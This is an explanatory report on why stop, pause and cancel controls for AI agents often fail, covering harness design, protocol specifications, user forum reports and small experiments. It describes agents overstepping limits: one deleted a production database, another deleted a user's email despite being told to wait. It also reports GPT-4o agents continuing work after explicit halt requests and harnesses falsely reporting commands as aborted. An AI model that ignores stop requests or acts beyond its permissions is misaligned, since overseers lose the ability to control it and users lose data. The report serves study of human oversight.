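# Controls on AI agents that users trust but that do not change what the system does

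## What it means for a control to work

An AI agent is software that works towards a user's goal by taking a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands, sending email or placing orders. Companies that sell agents supply controls, which are buttons and settings for stopping or pausing the agent, deleting its stored memory, and limiting what it may do. A control works if using it changes the running system in the way its label leads people to expect. Some controls change only the display, take effect late, or affect less of the system than the label suggests, and users often cannot tell these from working controls by looking at the screen.

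Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder, sees it deleting the wrong files and presses Stop. The screen immediately shows "stopped", but the agent has already launched a command that deletes files one after another, and the computer runs that command to the end. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, the user loses more than 4,000 files if the stop takes effect ten seconds late.

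Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has confirmed that a command can keep running after a user clicks the Stop button. In a thread on Cursor's support forum, *Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped*, a user with a version built in June 2026 complained that the agent kept changing files, and even committed code to the project's history, after they had stopped it. Cursor's staff replied that the button ends the agent's current turn, but that a command launched before the click "can keep running until it finishes". They could not determine what had happened in this case, because their logs showed both of the user's requests completing normally. The user answered that the interface should at least make the limit clear, so that people don't have to learn of it from unexpected changes to their files.

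### From the click to the system state

The gap between the button and the command comes from how developers build agents. An agent is built around a model, which on its own only produces text. A program called the harness passes the user's task to the model, acts on the model's replies by running commands or opening files, reports the results to the model, and repeats this until the task is finished. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, maps the parts of a harness, drawing on experience of building one, a desktop application called Crewroom, and testing ten others by hand. The model's reply can include a tool call, which is a request that the harness run a command, open a web page or send a message. Joshi treats the reply as a request, never a decision, because the harness is the part that acts on it. A harness may also start a helper agent, a second agent that works for the first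 and may keep running after the first has stopped.

A click on Stop therefore has some distance to travel, and it can run out of force at any point on the way.

| Part of the system | What a stop can change there | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The text and buttons on the screen | Everything behind the screen |
| Harness | No new requests to the model, no new tool calls | Work already in the hands of a tool |
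| Model | The reply breaks off | Any tool call the harness has already started |
| Tools | The running command and its child processes die | Commands the harness no longer waits for but has not killed; helper agents |
| Outside services | The service may cancel the job | An email on its way, a payment already taken |
| Stored data | Usually nothing | Deleted files stay deleted; passwords and access keys stay valid |

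The system state is what is actually the case, whatever the screen shows: which processes are running, what data the system holds, which credentials are valid, and which actions have taken place. The interface can redraw before the system state changes. In each of three runs, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the keyboard's interrupt command, four seconds into a 30-second command that Crewroom was running in its one-shot mode. The result "aborted before completion" came back at once, but the command kept running and finished its work. The interrupt did stop the harness from sending the model further requests. In a single run where Joshi interrupted the model in the middle of a reply, everything ended immediately. Crewroom is one developer's private application, so these runs show that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

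*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) evaluates controls at the commit point, the moment after which a tool can no longer undo its action on its own, such as when a mail server has accepted an email or a payment request has gone through. The paper defines a working control by four conditions, all measured at that point. No action that needs approval happens between the pause and the person's decision. An action the person rejects never happens. An action happens at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes. After the user sees that a run has stopped or timed out, no further action from that run takes effect. Khan notes that developers of agent frameworks, the toolkits used to build agents, have not adopted this standard as a formal specification. People infer it from the names of the controls, the documentation and practical guides.

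### Five ways to fall short

A placebo control is one that users believe works but that is connected to nothing behind the interface. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared what seven agent frameworks and protocols offer for halting work, and found that CrewAI had no stop or cancel function, only limits on time and on the number of steps. A developer can still add a Stop button to an application built on CrewAI, but it will stop something only if the developer also writes the code for that, for instance by killing the process.

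Other controls reach the right part of the system, but late. Zhan and colleagues report that in Microsoft's AutoGen framework, a termination condition takes effect after the current turn. Messages also take time to travel, so a cancellation may arrive after a tool's server has finished the job and sent its answer, according to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Whether the delay matters depends on the work. Stopping a web search late, for example, does almost no harm.

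A control also has to cover everything it is meant to stop. A2A, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, lets an operator cancel one task but has no command that cancels all of them, so the operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them there. In Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft framework, agents that have already received their messages keep working after someone cancels the joint job. Crewroom's interrupt has the same defect on a smaller scale. It stopped future requests to the model but not the command already running. Controls that act too late or too narrowly are partial controls. They are harder to detect than placebos because a user who checks will often see that they had some effect.

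A control may also be only a request to the model. When a user types "stop" into the chat, the model receives the word as text, like any other message, and the work ends if the model complies. This is a stop request. In an enforced stop, the harness or the operating system ends the work whether or not the model would have complied. Users may not be able to tell the two apart, since a button can also send a stop request. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment that delivered the halt as a notice appended to the output of the agent's own command. Cancellation between the harness and a tool can have the same weakness. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an extension for long-running jobs, a server that receives a cancel request must acknowledge it but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Zhan and colleagues found that cancellation was cooperative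 in this way in most of the frameworks they compared, and that only killing a process forced the work to end.

The last shortfall is in what the system reports about a control, not in the control itself. When Joshi made every request to the model fail with an "overloaded" error, Crewroom's built-in cap on retries worked as intended and stopped them after four to five minutes. But in three replayed runs, the row on the screen showed a stop time that was 5.0 to 5.2 minutes too late, because the developer had tied the display to a separate ten-minute deadline that the run never reached. This error was mild, since a user who believed the screen would have expected five more minutes of retries. A control can also fail in two of these ways at once, as when Crewroom's interrupt missed the running command and the display reported the command as aborted.

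### Careless use, placebos, bugs and limits

A person who clicks Approve on every request from the harness without reading it still has a working control, because clicking Reject would have stopped the action. The fault is in the person's decision. Khan also leaves the quality and timing of human decisions out of the definition of a working stop. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) covers both the person and the system under "meaningful human control", which requires more than the authority to operate a system. People must also understand how the system reaches its decisions, and their interventions must take effect. In the paper's example, if a doctor overrules a diagnostic program, the system has to put the doctor's revised result into effect. Inattentive approval is a failure on the human side, whereas the subject here is whether the control works when someone uses it. That question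 comes first in one respect, because reading an approval request carefully does not help if the action runs before the answer arrives.

Controls fail for different reasons. Some are deliberate placebos. Building managers have reportedly fitted offices with thermostats that regulate nothing, to keep the staff content. The agent failures described so far show no sign of such intent. They are bugs or design limits, and Cursor's forum has examples of both. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a user typed requests to stop and then pressed the stop and cancel buttons. The agent displayed "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." and immediately began a new task, looking for Python cache files and running more commands. Cursor's staff called this a critical bug. In another thread, *Stopping the agent when it is paused at a terminal command*, they described a similar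 failure as a known issue with a fix on the way. But in the earlier case, they told the user that a command may keep running after the user presses Stop. They presented this as how the product behaves and advised the user to require approval for every action instead.

Developers are honest about a design limit to the extent that users can find out about it before they rely on the control. Model Context Protocol goes some way towards this. It lets a server ignore a cancellation it cannot carry out, but it also includes advice to show in the interface that the user has requested a cancellation. The interface can then accurately display "cancellation requested" as soon as the user clicks, even if the task is never cancelled. People can often dispute whether a failure is a bug or a design limit, and Khan leaves that question to the maintainers of each framework because the outcome for the operator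 is the same. That seems right for measurement, since deleted files are gone whether the developer intended the failure, overlooked it or accepted it. The difference still matters for assigning blame and for deciding how to repair the control.

### The control effect

The obvious way to measure a control is to count how often the promised state, meaning the state its label leads the user to expect, follows when someone uses it. That count flatters the control, because it includes every case in which the same thing would have happened anyway. The control effect subtracts those cases:

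**Control effect = P(promised state | control used) − P(promised state | control not used)**

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that". A control has an effect of 1 if the promised state always occurs with it and never occurs without it. A placebo has an effect of 0. The effect is negative if using the control makes the promised state less likely.

Suppose a tester runs the same task 200 times and marks the same moment in each run. In 100 runs, the tester presses Stop at that moment, and the agent takes no further action in 90 of them. In the other 100, the tester does nothing, and the agent still takes no further action in 60 of them, because it has finished its work and is only writing its closing message. The control effect is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Counting only the runs with a click would have given 0.90. An effect of 0.30 doesn't mean the button is poor, because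 only 40 runs in 100 had anything left to stop. No button could have scored above 0.40 in this test, and this one prevented further action in about 30 of those 40 runs.

Real agents also stop on their own. In about three weeks of one person's use of Crewroom, Joshi's logs recorded 320 turns that completed and 40 that the person stopped. Khan observed something closer to the second term of the formula while measuring how often models propose risky combinations of actions. In 20 of 100 runs on one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, looked up the information it needed and then ended its reply without taking the consequential action, though nobody had used any control. If a user had pressed a nonworking Stop button just after the lookups in those 20 runs, the button would have seemed to work every time.

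A user who presses Stop once sees only one run. If the agent then falls silent, the user cannot replay the same moment to find out what would have happened without the press. Repeating the press gives limited evidence. With the invented numbers above, a button connected to nothing would appear to work three times in a row with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, against about 0.73 for the real one. Even a user who pressed Stop hundreds of times would learn only the first term of the formula, the 0.90. Users cannot estimate the second term from the runs they left alone, because people tend to press Stop when an agent is busy doing something they dislike, so the runs they leave alone are mostly the ones that were going well. For the same reason, Joshi's 320 completed turns are not a fair comparison for the 40 stopped ones. Users also cannot estimate the second term from their sense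 of being in control. Estimating it takes paired tests, in which matched runs differ only in whether someone uses the control.

The result also depends on which promise the tester writes down. Suppose the promise for Crewroom's interrupt is "the running command does not finish its work". The command finished in all three runs with the interrupt, so the first term is 0 in that small sample and the estimated effect cannot be positive. If the promise is instead "the harness sends the model no further request", that promise held in the same three runs, and the size of the effect depends on how often the harness would have sent another request without the interrupt. A tester who reports an effect for "Stop" therefore has to name the promise. The test also has to compare the screen with the system state, because the formula does not detect a false display. Crewroom's cap on retries could score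 1 even if the screen showed the wrong stop time.

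## Stop and pause buttons: what happens after the click

When someone presses Stop partway through a task, the agent's work can be in as many as eight places. The model may be writing a reply while a tool runs, a failed request waits to be retried, and an approval request is open on the screen. A helper agent may be doing part of the job. Messages may be waiting in a queue, a schedule may be set to start more work tomorrow, and a remote server may be processing a request from the agent. Each of these needs its own code to stop it, and if the developer leaves one out, the button stops only part of the work.

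### What a stop has to reach

The model's reply is the easiest part to end, because the harness can close the connection and throw away the text, but actions the reply has already started may continue. Joshi found that the hand-tested harnesses start read-only tools, such as file searches, before the reply is complete. One failure in Joshi's catalogue is a command from a discarded reply that keeps running under an identifier the model never received, so the model cannot refer to it afterwards.

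A running command often starts other commands, and killing the first can leave the others alive, so the harness has to kill the process group, a set of processes that the operating system can signal together. In 15 of 88 one-shot runs of Crewroom, processes that tools had started were still alive one second after the program exited. Joshi did not measure how long they lasted. Some processes should survive a stop, such as a web server that the agent started in the background earlier at the user's request, so the harness also has to record which turn each process belongs to. Time limits depend on the same mechanism. In one run, Joshi gave a command a three-second limit. Crewroom reported a timeout, but the command kept running until it finished and held up the turn for 45 seconds.

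Retries are easy to miss because much of the time nothing is running. In Joshi's overload test, Crewroom sent 18 requests in six bursts. Between bursts, only a timer is pending, and a stop has to cancel it or the agent will start again. Joshi also lists the case of a harness that treats a stop during this wait as another failure, which is a serious mistake because the code retries after failures.

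Stopping helper agents usually requires one signal that reaches all of them. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an open framework for coding agents in which the main agent and its helpers keep separate histories and task lists but share a single abort controller, so one cancellation ends them all. Commands that a helper has launched can keep running after the helper stops, and Joshi lists some that do.

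Sema Code also queues messages that arrive while the agent is busy, and merges waiting text messages into one prompt when the agent becomes free. If a stop button ends the current job without emptying such a queue, the next message can start the agent again. A user who types "stop" into the chat may only be adding a message to the queue, behind the work it was meant to end. An agent can also start a turn on a schedule, or when a notice arrives hours later that a usage limit has reset. A button that ends only the current turn leaves those triggers in place.

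An agent working on a remote server may have no stop button of its own. GitLab's *Ability to cancel a flow session*, an entry in its issue tracker, describes remote agent sessions that a user could end only by shutting down the whole pipeline, the automated series of jobs in which the session ran. This does stop the agent, but it shuts down more than it should. It also produces misleading errors, because a pipeline that a user stopped looks much like one that failed.

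### Races between the stop and the work

Even a harness that reaches all eight places can respond to a stop too late. Suppose the model's reply contains three tool calls, and the harness checks for a stop once per step, before it starts any of the reply's tools. The user presses Stop while the first tool is running. The harness has already checked for this step, so the second and third tools start anyway. Joshi's remedy is to check before every tool start and every new request to the model, which adds a little work each time.

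Another race condition can occur when the agent asks for permission to run a command and the user presses Stop instead of answering. If the request stays open on a phone or in a second window, someone may click Allow a few minutes later, and the harness runs the command even though the turn is supposed to be over. To prevent this, the harness gives each approval request its own identifier, withdraws open requests when the user stops the turn, and refuses any later answers.

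Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to code editors and similar programs, has changed which side must cancel pending permission requests after a user clicks stop. The protocol's *Request cancellation* states that in version 1 the editor must answer all pending requests as "cancelled" when it sends the stop. In version 2, sending the stop does not cancel them automatically, and the agent has to send a separate cancellation for each. Either rule gets the requests cancelled if developers follow it, but under version 2 an Allow button can keep working until the agent's cancellation arrives.

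Some harnesses wrongly report a stop to the model as a refusal. Joshi describes a case in which pressing stop closes an approval request and the model receives "denied, do not retry". When the user returns to the task, the model may avoid a step that the user never objected to.

A cancellation can also reach a server before the request it is meant to cancel. In the Ruby toolkit for Model Context Protocol, this can happen because the two can travel over separate connections. The server doesn't yet have a request with that number, so it is allowed to ignore the cancellation and can then run the request when it arrives. The program that asked for the cancellation gets a "cancelled" error whether or not the server runs the request.

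Races like these seldom show up in a single test. Joshi repeated two kinds of stop thirty times each, one with an approval request open and one during a slow hook (a program the user has set to run at fixed points). One of Crewroom's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause. A developer who pressed the button only twice would probably have missed the failure.

### Five conditions and one builder's results

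Joshi lists five clauses that a stop should guarantee and tags each with the state of the evidence in Crewroom. "Tested" means a test of the clause existed and passed. "Open" means the clause was unresolved or a run had shown it to be false.

| After the harness accepts a stop | Tag |
|---|---|
| No tool starts, and the harness creates no new request to the model | Tested |
| The harness withdraws every open approval request of that turn | Tested |
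| The chat's helper agents stop and report who stopped them | Tested |
| The harness later tells the model only what is true | Open |
| The program runs its closing hooks and exits with its stated code | Open |

None of the five clauses requires the command already running to end. Joshi's proposed test is stricter because it also checks for live child processes. The time limit in the first clause starts when the harness accepts the stop, but the user starts waiting at the click. A harness that is slow to accept the stop could therefore satisfy the clause and still disappoint the user.

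The last two clauses are Open because of the Ctrl-C test, in which Crewroom reported a command as aborted while it ran to the end. Crewroom waited for the command to finish, then exited with code 0, which by convention means success. A script that had launched Crewroom would have treated the run as successful, and a model that resumed the task would have worked from a false report that the command never finished. If that command had sent an email, the model might have sent it again.

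In Joshi's small comparison, killing the whole program ended the work and left an accurate record, while the normal stop did neither. Joshi killed Crewroom four seconds into a 30-second command, and the command stopped too in all three runs. When the session resumed, the model received a message from the harness that the outcome was unknown and that it should check.

Joshi also scored Crewroom against a 30-item checklist covering the whole harness. Eleven items passed, 14 failed, and 5 were not tested. Stopping was among the failures. Approval requests were not tested because the mode under test never issues them. A single counterexample was enough to fail an item, and one fault could fail several items, so the 14 failures come from 12 distinct observations.

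Joshi tested a single harness, having also built it and written the checklist and scoring rule, and there was no second rater. Most scenarios ran once, with scripted replies in place of a real model. The failures probably happened, since Joshi had little reason to exaggerate them, but the proportion of 14 in 30 does not show how often stop buttons fail in other products.

### What users have reported

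Users of commercial products report some of the same failures. The Cursor agent that said it had stopped and then began a new task was running in a build from late December 2025. After updating Cursor, its user wrote that the problem had not come back. A later post in the same thread, *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, lists a newer version, built on 1 January 2026, and includes the complaint that it "keeps happening".

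In *Stopping the agent when it is paused at a terminal command*, a Cursor user describes pressing Stop while a command was waiting for approval, because they wanted the agent to do something else. The agent skipped the command and carried on. The user noted that this can be worse than letting the command run, because the agent's next steps depend on output that never arrives. The user also says Cursor once had a button for rejecting a command and suggesting an alternative, but removed it on the grounds that Stop did the same thing.

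A third user, in *Cursor won't stop sometimes*, described an agent that went quiet after several presses of the button and then resumed changing files. They argued that stopping should not be up to the model. Cursor replied that this was a known issue but did not give the cause. A leftover retry timer, a queued message or a notice from a background command could each produce the same behaviour, whether or not the model disregarded the instruction to stop.

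Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu, in *[Antigravity IDE / Agent Execution] Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, reported that Google's Antigravity, another code editor with an agent, had no working way to interrupt a tool while it ran. Typing a request to stop did not help, because the program held the message back and showed the notice "Executor has not processed the previous input yet". The reply on Google's forum advised closing and restarting the application, or waiting for a 30-second timeout.

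Cursor similarly advised users to close the terminal, restart the editor if the agent no longer responds, and close the chat as a last resort. Joshi's hard-kill runs give this advice some support, but only for Crewroom. In other harnesses, Joshi saw tools keep running after the harness crashed. Another listed risk is that the harness wrongly treats the interrupted turn as a crash and resumes the stopped work after a restart. After restarting, it is worth checking whether the command is still running and whether the agent has gone back to its task.

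These reports establish that users of shipped products encountered these failures and, in Cursor's case, that the company recognised the problem. They don't show how often the buttons fail, because people write to a bug forum when a button has failed them, and nobody in these threads knows how many other presses worked.

### Buttons that pass the request on

Cursor and Antigravity each come from a company that supplies both the button and the harness behind it, whereas Slack, the workplace chat service, supplies a button for agents that other developers build and run. In August, Slack's *The next wave of Agent messaging experience* (2026) announced a new system of agent sessions, each with a title, a status and a stop button. The new system replaces an older interface that Slack will retire in February 2027.

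When a user clicks the stop button, Slack sends an event to the developer's app. According to Slack's *Agent sessions*, the app should then stop its work, clean up, confirm to the user that the work has stopped, and change the session's status. Slack does not change the status itself. It does cut off any message the agent is streaming into the chat, according to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, but leaves everything else to the app. New text therefore stops appearing even if the app ignores the event and keeps updating, say, a customer database.

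Slack shows a stop button only if the app has subscribed to the stop event. Otherwise, users see a loading indicator with no button. This is a good protection against placebos, but subscribing only means that the app will receive the event, and the documentation describes no check that the app acts on it. The button can also disappear while the app is still working. It appears only while a session is marked "processing", and after an hour Slack automatically changes that status to "active", meaning ready for the next prompt, unless the app renews it. An app that works for 90 minutes without renewing the status would look finished and lose its stop button after 60.

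The protocols that connect agents to tools similarly leave it largely to the receiving side whether to stop. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), in the July 2026 version of the rules, a server that receives a cancellation "should" stop processing, free its resources and send no response. The word "should" makes this a recommendation rather than a requirement. When the agent reaches a tool over the web, the server is required to treat a closed connection as a cancellation, so it cannot distinguish a user who presses Stop from one whose laptop loses its wireless signal.

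Model Context Protocol also recommends that the agent's side ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled a request. This keeps stale text out of the conversation, but that text may be the only evidence that the tool finished its job. Under the protocol's extension for long-running tasks, a server may acknowledge a cancellation and still list the task as "working", and the task may end up as "completed". The agent's side is nevertheless allowed to delete its own records of the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation request, without checking again. A developer who relies on this permission will not find out whether the stop worked. To find out, the developer can keep the records and continue asking the server for the task's final status.

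The Agent Client Protocol covers communication between the editor and the agent. An early release, *agent-client-protocol 0.1.1*, recommends that after a cancellation the agent stop its requests to the model as soon as possible and abort all tool calls in progress. This is more than many users are promised, but agents are not required to do it. In version 1 of the protocol, passing the cancellation on to a terminal command is optional.

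Microsoft's interface for agents that run on its own servers has the firmest wording. Its *Stop a session* describes a call that "terminates" the session and returns an empty reply on success. Microsoft can offer this because it controls the machines on which the session runs, whereas an editor connected to someone else's server can only request a stop. Because the reply is empty, it does not list what the session had already sent to other services.

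### Pausing and taking over

Pausing, unlike stopping, implies that the work can continue later as if nothing had happened. The harness can send no more requests to the model and start no more tools, but a command already running in the background continues unless the operating system suspends it. Jobs on remote servers also continue. Meanwhile, colleagues edit files, prices change and login sessions expire.

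The most common pause is one the agent starts itself, when the harness asks the user for approval and waits. Joshi could observe this behaviour in five other harnesses, four of which waited without a time limit. But the task may expire during the wait. Under Model Context Protocol's rules for long tasks, a server that needs an answer from the user marks the task "input required". It may also set a lifetime for the task, after which it can mark the task as failed and later delete it, so a user who clicks Allow late may be approving a task that no longer exists. The specification's examples use lifetimes of one minute and one hour.

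The problem is worse when the task still exists but the approval is out of date. Suppose an agent asks at noon to overwrite a report with a corrected version, and the user agrees at six, unaware that a colleague has since added two pages. The user has approved the action in good faith, and the harness runs it exactly once, deleting the new pages. This would satisfy all of Khan's conditions for a working control. To catch the problem, the harness has to compare the state when it resumes with the state when it paused. Wang and colleagues give each agent in Sema Code a record of when it last read each file. A harness would need this information to notice that a file had changed and reread it before writing.

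In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user operates the browser or other environment directly or takes on some steps of the work. They point out that both depend on whether the system aborts at once or finishes the current step, and on what it can roll back. The study covers what the interfaces offer and does not measure how often an interruption succeeds.

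Unfinished actions are harder to handle when the user takes over, because the user and the agent may both be acting on the same page. If the agent clicked "Place order" just before the user took the mouse, the order may go through while the user is still correcting the address. The harness has to settle or report any unfinished action before it hands over control. When the user hands control back, the agent's information about the page is out of date, and its plan may include steps the user has already done. If it resumes its old plan, it could fill in a second form or buy a second ticket, so it needs to check the page again and work out what remains.

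### When no button is fast enough

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reported that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his own account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, under the name lifeof_jer. A single call to Railway, the company's hosting provider, took nine seconds to remove the database and all the backups stored at the same level.

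The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* reports that the agent found a mismatch between credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token, and the company had not realised what the token could do. Part of this account comes from the chatbot's own explanation, which is weak evidence about why the agent acted. PocketOS eventually recovered its data.

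Anyone trying to stop the deletion had at most nine seconds. They would have had to be watching, understand that this single call would destroy the whole live database, and get a stop to Railway before Railway committed to the deletion, which may have happened well before the nine seconds were up. Stopping the harness after that point would have changed nothing. By contrast, stopping Claude Code halfway through its file-by-file deletion would have saved about half of the files.

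*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies reported agent incidents and separates cases in which nobody intervened in time from those in which someone intervened but the intervention failed. The PocketOS incident is of the first kind. A better stop button would not have helped, but a pause before the call could have, as could a token without permission to delete production data.

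### The case for a slow stop

Stopping a program immediately can also do damage. A program that dies halfway through writing a file can leave the file cut short, and an installer that dies halfway can leave parts of two versions mixed together. Wang and colleagues, who built Sema Code, considered users who switch to a new session while the agent is still generating code. They warn that killing the process at that moment might leave residual files or corrupted memory. Sema Code instead records the new session and sends the old task an abort signal. The new session begins only after the old task has run its own clean-up code.

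Crewroom's recovery after a hard kill only partly answers this objection. The harness recovered because it writes each action to a log before starting it. The log protects the record of the conversation, but not a spreadsheet that the command was halfway through saving. The harness could only report to the model that the outcome was unknown.

The strength of this defence depends on the command. It is worth giving a program half a second to finish saving a file. But a command that is deleting the wrong folder does more damage every second, and letting the current step finish means deleting the rest. The harness often cannot distinguish these cases from the text of the command, while the user who pressed Stop usually has a good idea which it is. Many command-line programs treat the first Ctrl-C as a request to finish up and the second as an order to quit immediately. An agent could do the same,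 provided that the grace period has a fixed limit of a few seconds. Crewroom had no such limit in the Ctrl-C test and waited about half a minute because the command happened to take that long.

### What the screen should show

A slow stop is much easier to accept if the screen shows that commands are still running. If it shows "stopped" while two commands are still running, the user will look away and miss the chance to kill them, pull the network cable, or decide to wait.

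The harness can write such a line only from its own records, such as its list of live processes, and not from the model's statements. The Cursor agent announced in a chat that it had stopped, but nothing tied that message to what the harness was running. Joshi's rule for displays is that every number on the screen should come from the record that drove the behaviour. The catalogue of failures includes a chat that shows "Nothing running" while it waits for approval and one that shows "Done" with messages still in the queue.

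An editor can follow a protocol and still mislead its user about whether an agent has stopped. Agent Client Protocol's *Prompt lifecycle* requires an agent to report "idle" when its foreground work ends, even if background activity continues. It also lets the agent start new foreground work from a background result, without any message from the user. If an editor displayed "idle" as "stopped", its user might then see the agent start working again. The editor also needs the number of background jobs, to show next to the status.

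| What the harness knows | What the screen can truthfully show |
|---|---|
| The user has clicked, and the harness has not yet accepted the stop | "Stop requested" |
| Nothing new will start, but two commands are alive | "Stopping, two commands still running" |
| A remote server has acknowledged the cancellation but given no final status | "Cancellation requested, the server may still finish the job" |
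| The turn is over, and a background command remains | "Idle, one background command running" |
| Every process has ended, and an email went out before the click | "Stopped. One email had already gone out" |

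## Asking the model to stop

Typing "stop" into the chat usually only asks the model to stop. The model reads the message along with the original task, its earlier replies and the results of its tool calls, and it may respond with another tool call, which the harness then runs.

Whether a typed request to stop works therefore depends on what else the model has read, which a user in a hurry cannot check. In one test in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Thamilvendhan Munirathinam had agents log in to a server whose welcome message told AI agents to disconnect. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, withdrew in all five trials. When its instructions also stated that the owner had authorised the work, it went ahead in four trials out of five. That may have been the right decision, since owners can overrule the notices on their own servers.

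### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, could not stop an agent from deleting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer, in her case a Mac mini, and takes instructions through messaging apps. By her account, she asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*). The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*). Her real inbox was so large that the conversation no longer fit in the model's context window. The harness then compacted the conversation, replacing older messages with a summary that left out her instruction to wait.

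Yue tried to stop the agent by messaging it from her phone. The screenshot she posted shows four messages in about three minutes. OpenClaw's harness had a list of phrases that would end a run, but none of her messages was on the list. The developers changed the list soon afterwards.

| Time | Yue's message | On the list then? | On the list after the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 PM | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No | No |
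| 6:01 PM | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 PM | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

Meanwhile the agent kept issuing commands to trash old mail, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini. She later told the agent she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host", a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent apologised and promised it would not happen again.

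Accounts differ on how much she lost. Goldman reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. One of the commands in the screenshot targeted mail from before 15 February that was not on a list to keep, so part of the inbox probably survived.

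### One chat box, two kinds of stop

Yue could probably have stopped the agent from her phone by sending only the word "stop". OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the old code compared each incoming message with six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". If the whole message was one of these, or the command "/stop", the harness aborted the run without calling the model. It also cleared the queue and stopped any helper agents. Two of Yue's messages began with "stop" but contained other words, so they were stop requests rather than enforced stops. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters pointed this out to her at the time.

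The change added 14 phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and made the harness ignore punctuation at the end of a message. Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, added "do not do that" and stop words in other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). This helps people who type what Yue typed. But the whole message still has to match, so "stop deleting my emails" goes to the model like any other text. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists "halt" and no longer lists "wait".

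By default, OpenClaw now passes any other message to the model at the next break between replies. Users can instead choose a setting that makes every new message abort the run and start a fresh one. With that setting, even Yue's question at 6:00 would have interrupted the deletions. Wang and colleagues classified 695 agent incidents and concluded that what a person can stop depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model.

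The enforced stop also has gaps. To end a command that the agent has left running in the background, the documentation tells users to ask the agent to kill it, which makes that stop a request again. The Openclaw Newsletter (2026) for June reports a fix for a bug that made "/stop" do nothing while the harness was compacting the conversation at a user's command.

The screenshot does not show whether the model read Yue's messages and carried on, or whether the messages sat in a queue until it was too late. Typing stop failed either way, but only the first case would be evidence about how models respond to being asked to stop.

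### A halt during a health check

Munirathinam could separate these possibilities by controlling when and in what form the model received the request. Each agent had to check a server's health and then write a summary. Its only tool ran commands on the server. The agent chose the commands itself, usually four, to look up disk space, memory, system load and the busiest programs. None of these commands could change anything. After the agent's first or second command, the experiment delivered a halt request, which told the agent to issue no more commands, report what it had done and why it had stopped, and return control to its operator.

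In half of the halted runs, this text appeared at the end of the command's output, below the figures the agent had asked for. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation. A third group of runs had no halt. The models were GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and each of the three conditions had 20 runs.

No agent stopped in any of the 40 runs where it was asked to. After the request, the agents ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was nearly all that remained of the task. The 20 runs without a request also continued to the end. Agents acknowledged the request in all 20 runs where it appeared in the conversation, but in none of the 20 where it appeared in the tool output. When they did acknowledge it, they typically finished the remaining commands and wrote the summary first, and sometimes apologized.

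Models have good reason to ignore instructions in tool output, because attackers plant instructions in web pages and files, and an agent that obeyed any text it came across would be easy to hijack. That could excuse the first group but not the second, where the instruction to halt arrived as an ordinary message and the agents reported seeing it.

The second group has a different excuse, which is that only two harmless checks were left, so finishing them and then reporting the request was mild disobedience. Munirathinam acknowledges that the scoring does not distinguish winding down from ignoring the request. Still, the instruction was to run no further commands, and in an inbox each further command could have deleted another batch of emails.

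The result does not hold for every model. Munirathinam repeated the test with the halt in the tool output and added Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in 0 of 20 runs. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 and acknowledged the halt in 19, including three in which it continued. Without a halt, Gemini completed the check in all ten runs. The request therefore had a control effect of 0.80 − 0 = 0.80 for Gemini and 0 for GPT-4o-mini.

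A model's response to a notice before it starts work is a poor guide to what it will do halfway through. When the server's welcome message told agents to leave, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in 20 of 20 runs and Gemini in 11 of 20, but in the halt test Gemini complied more often than GPT-4o-mini. Munirathinam concludes that requests work less well in the middle of a task than at the start. That is true of the OpenAI models, but Gemini complied more often in the middle. The two tests used different tasks and wording, so the comparison is rough.

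### Taking the decision away from the model

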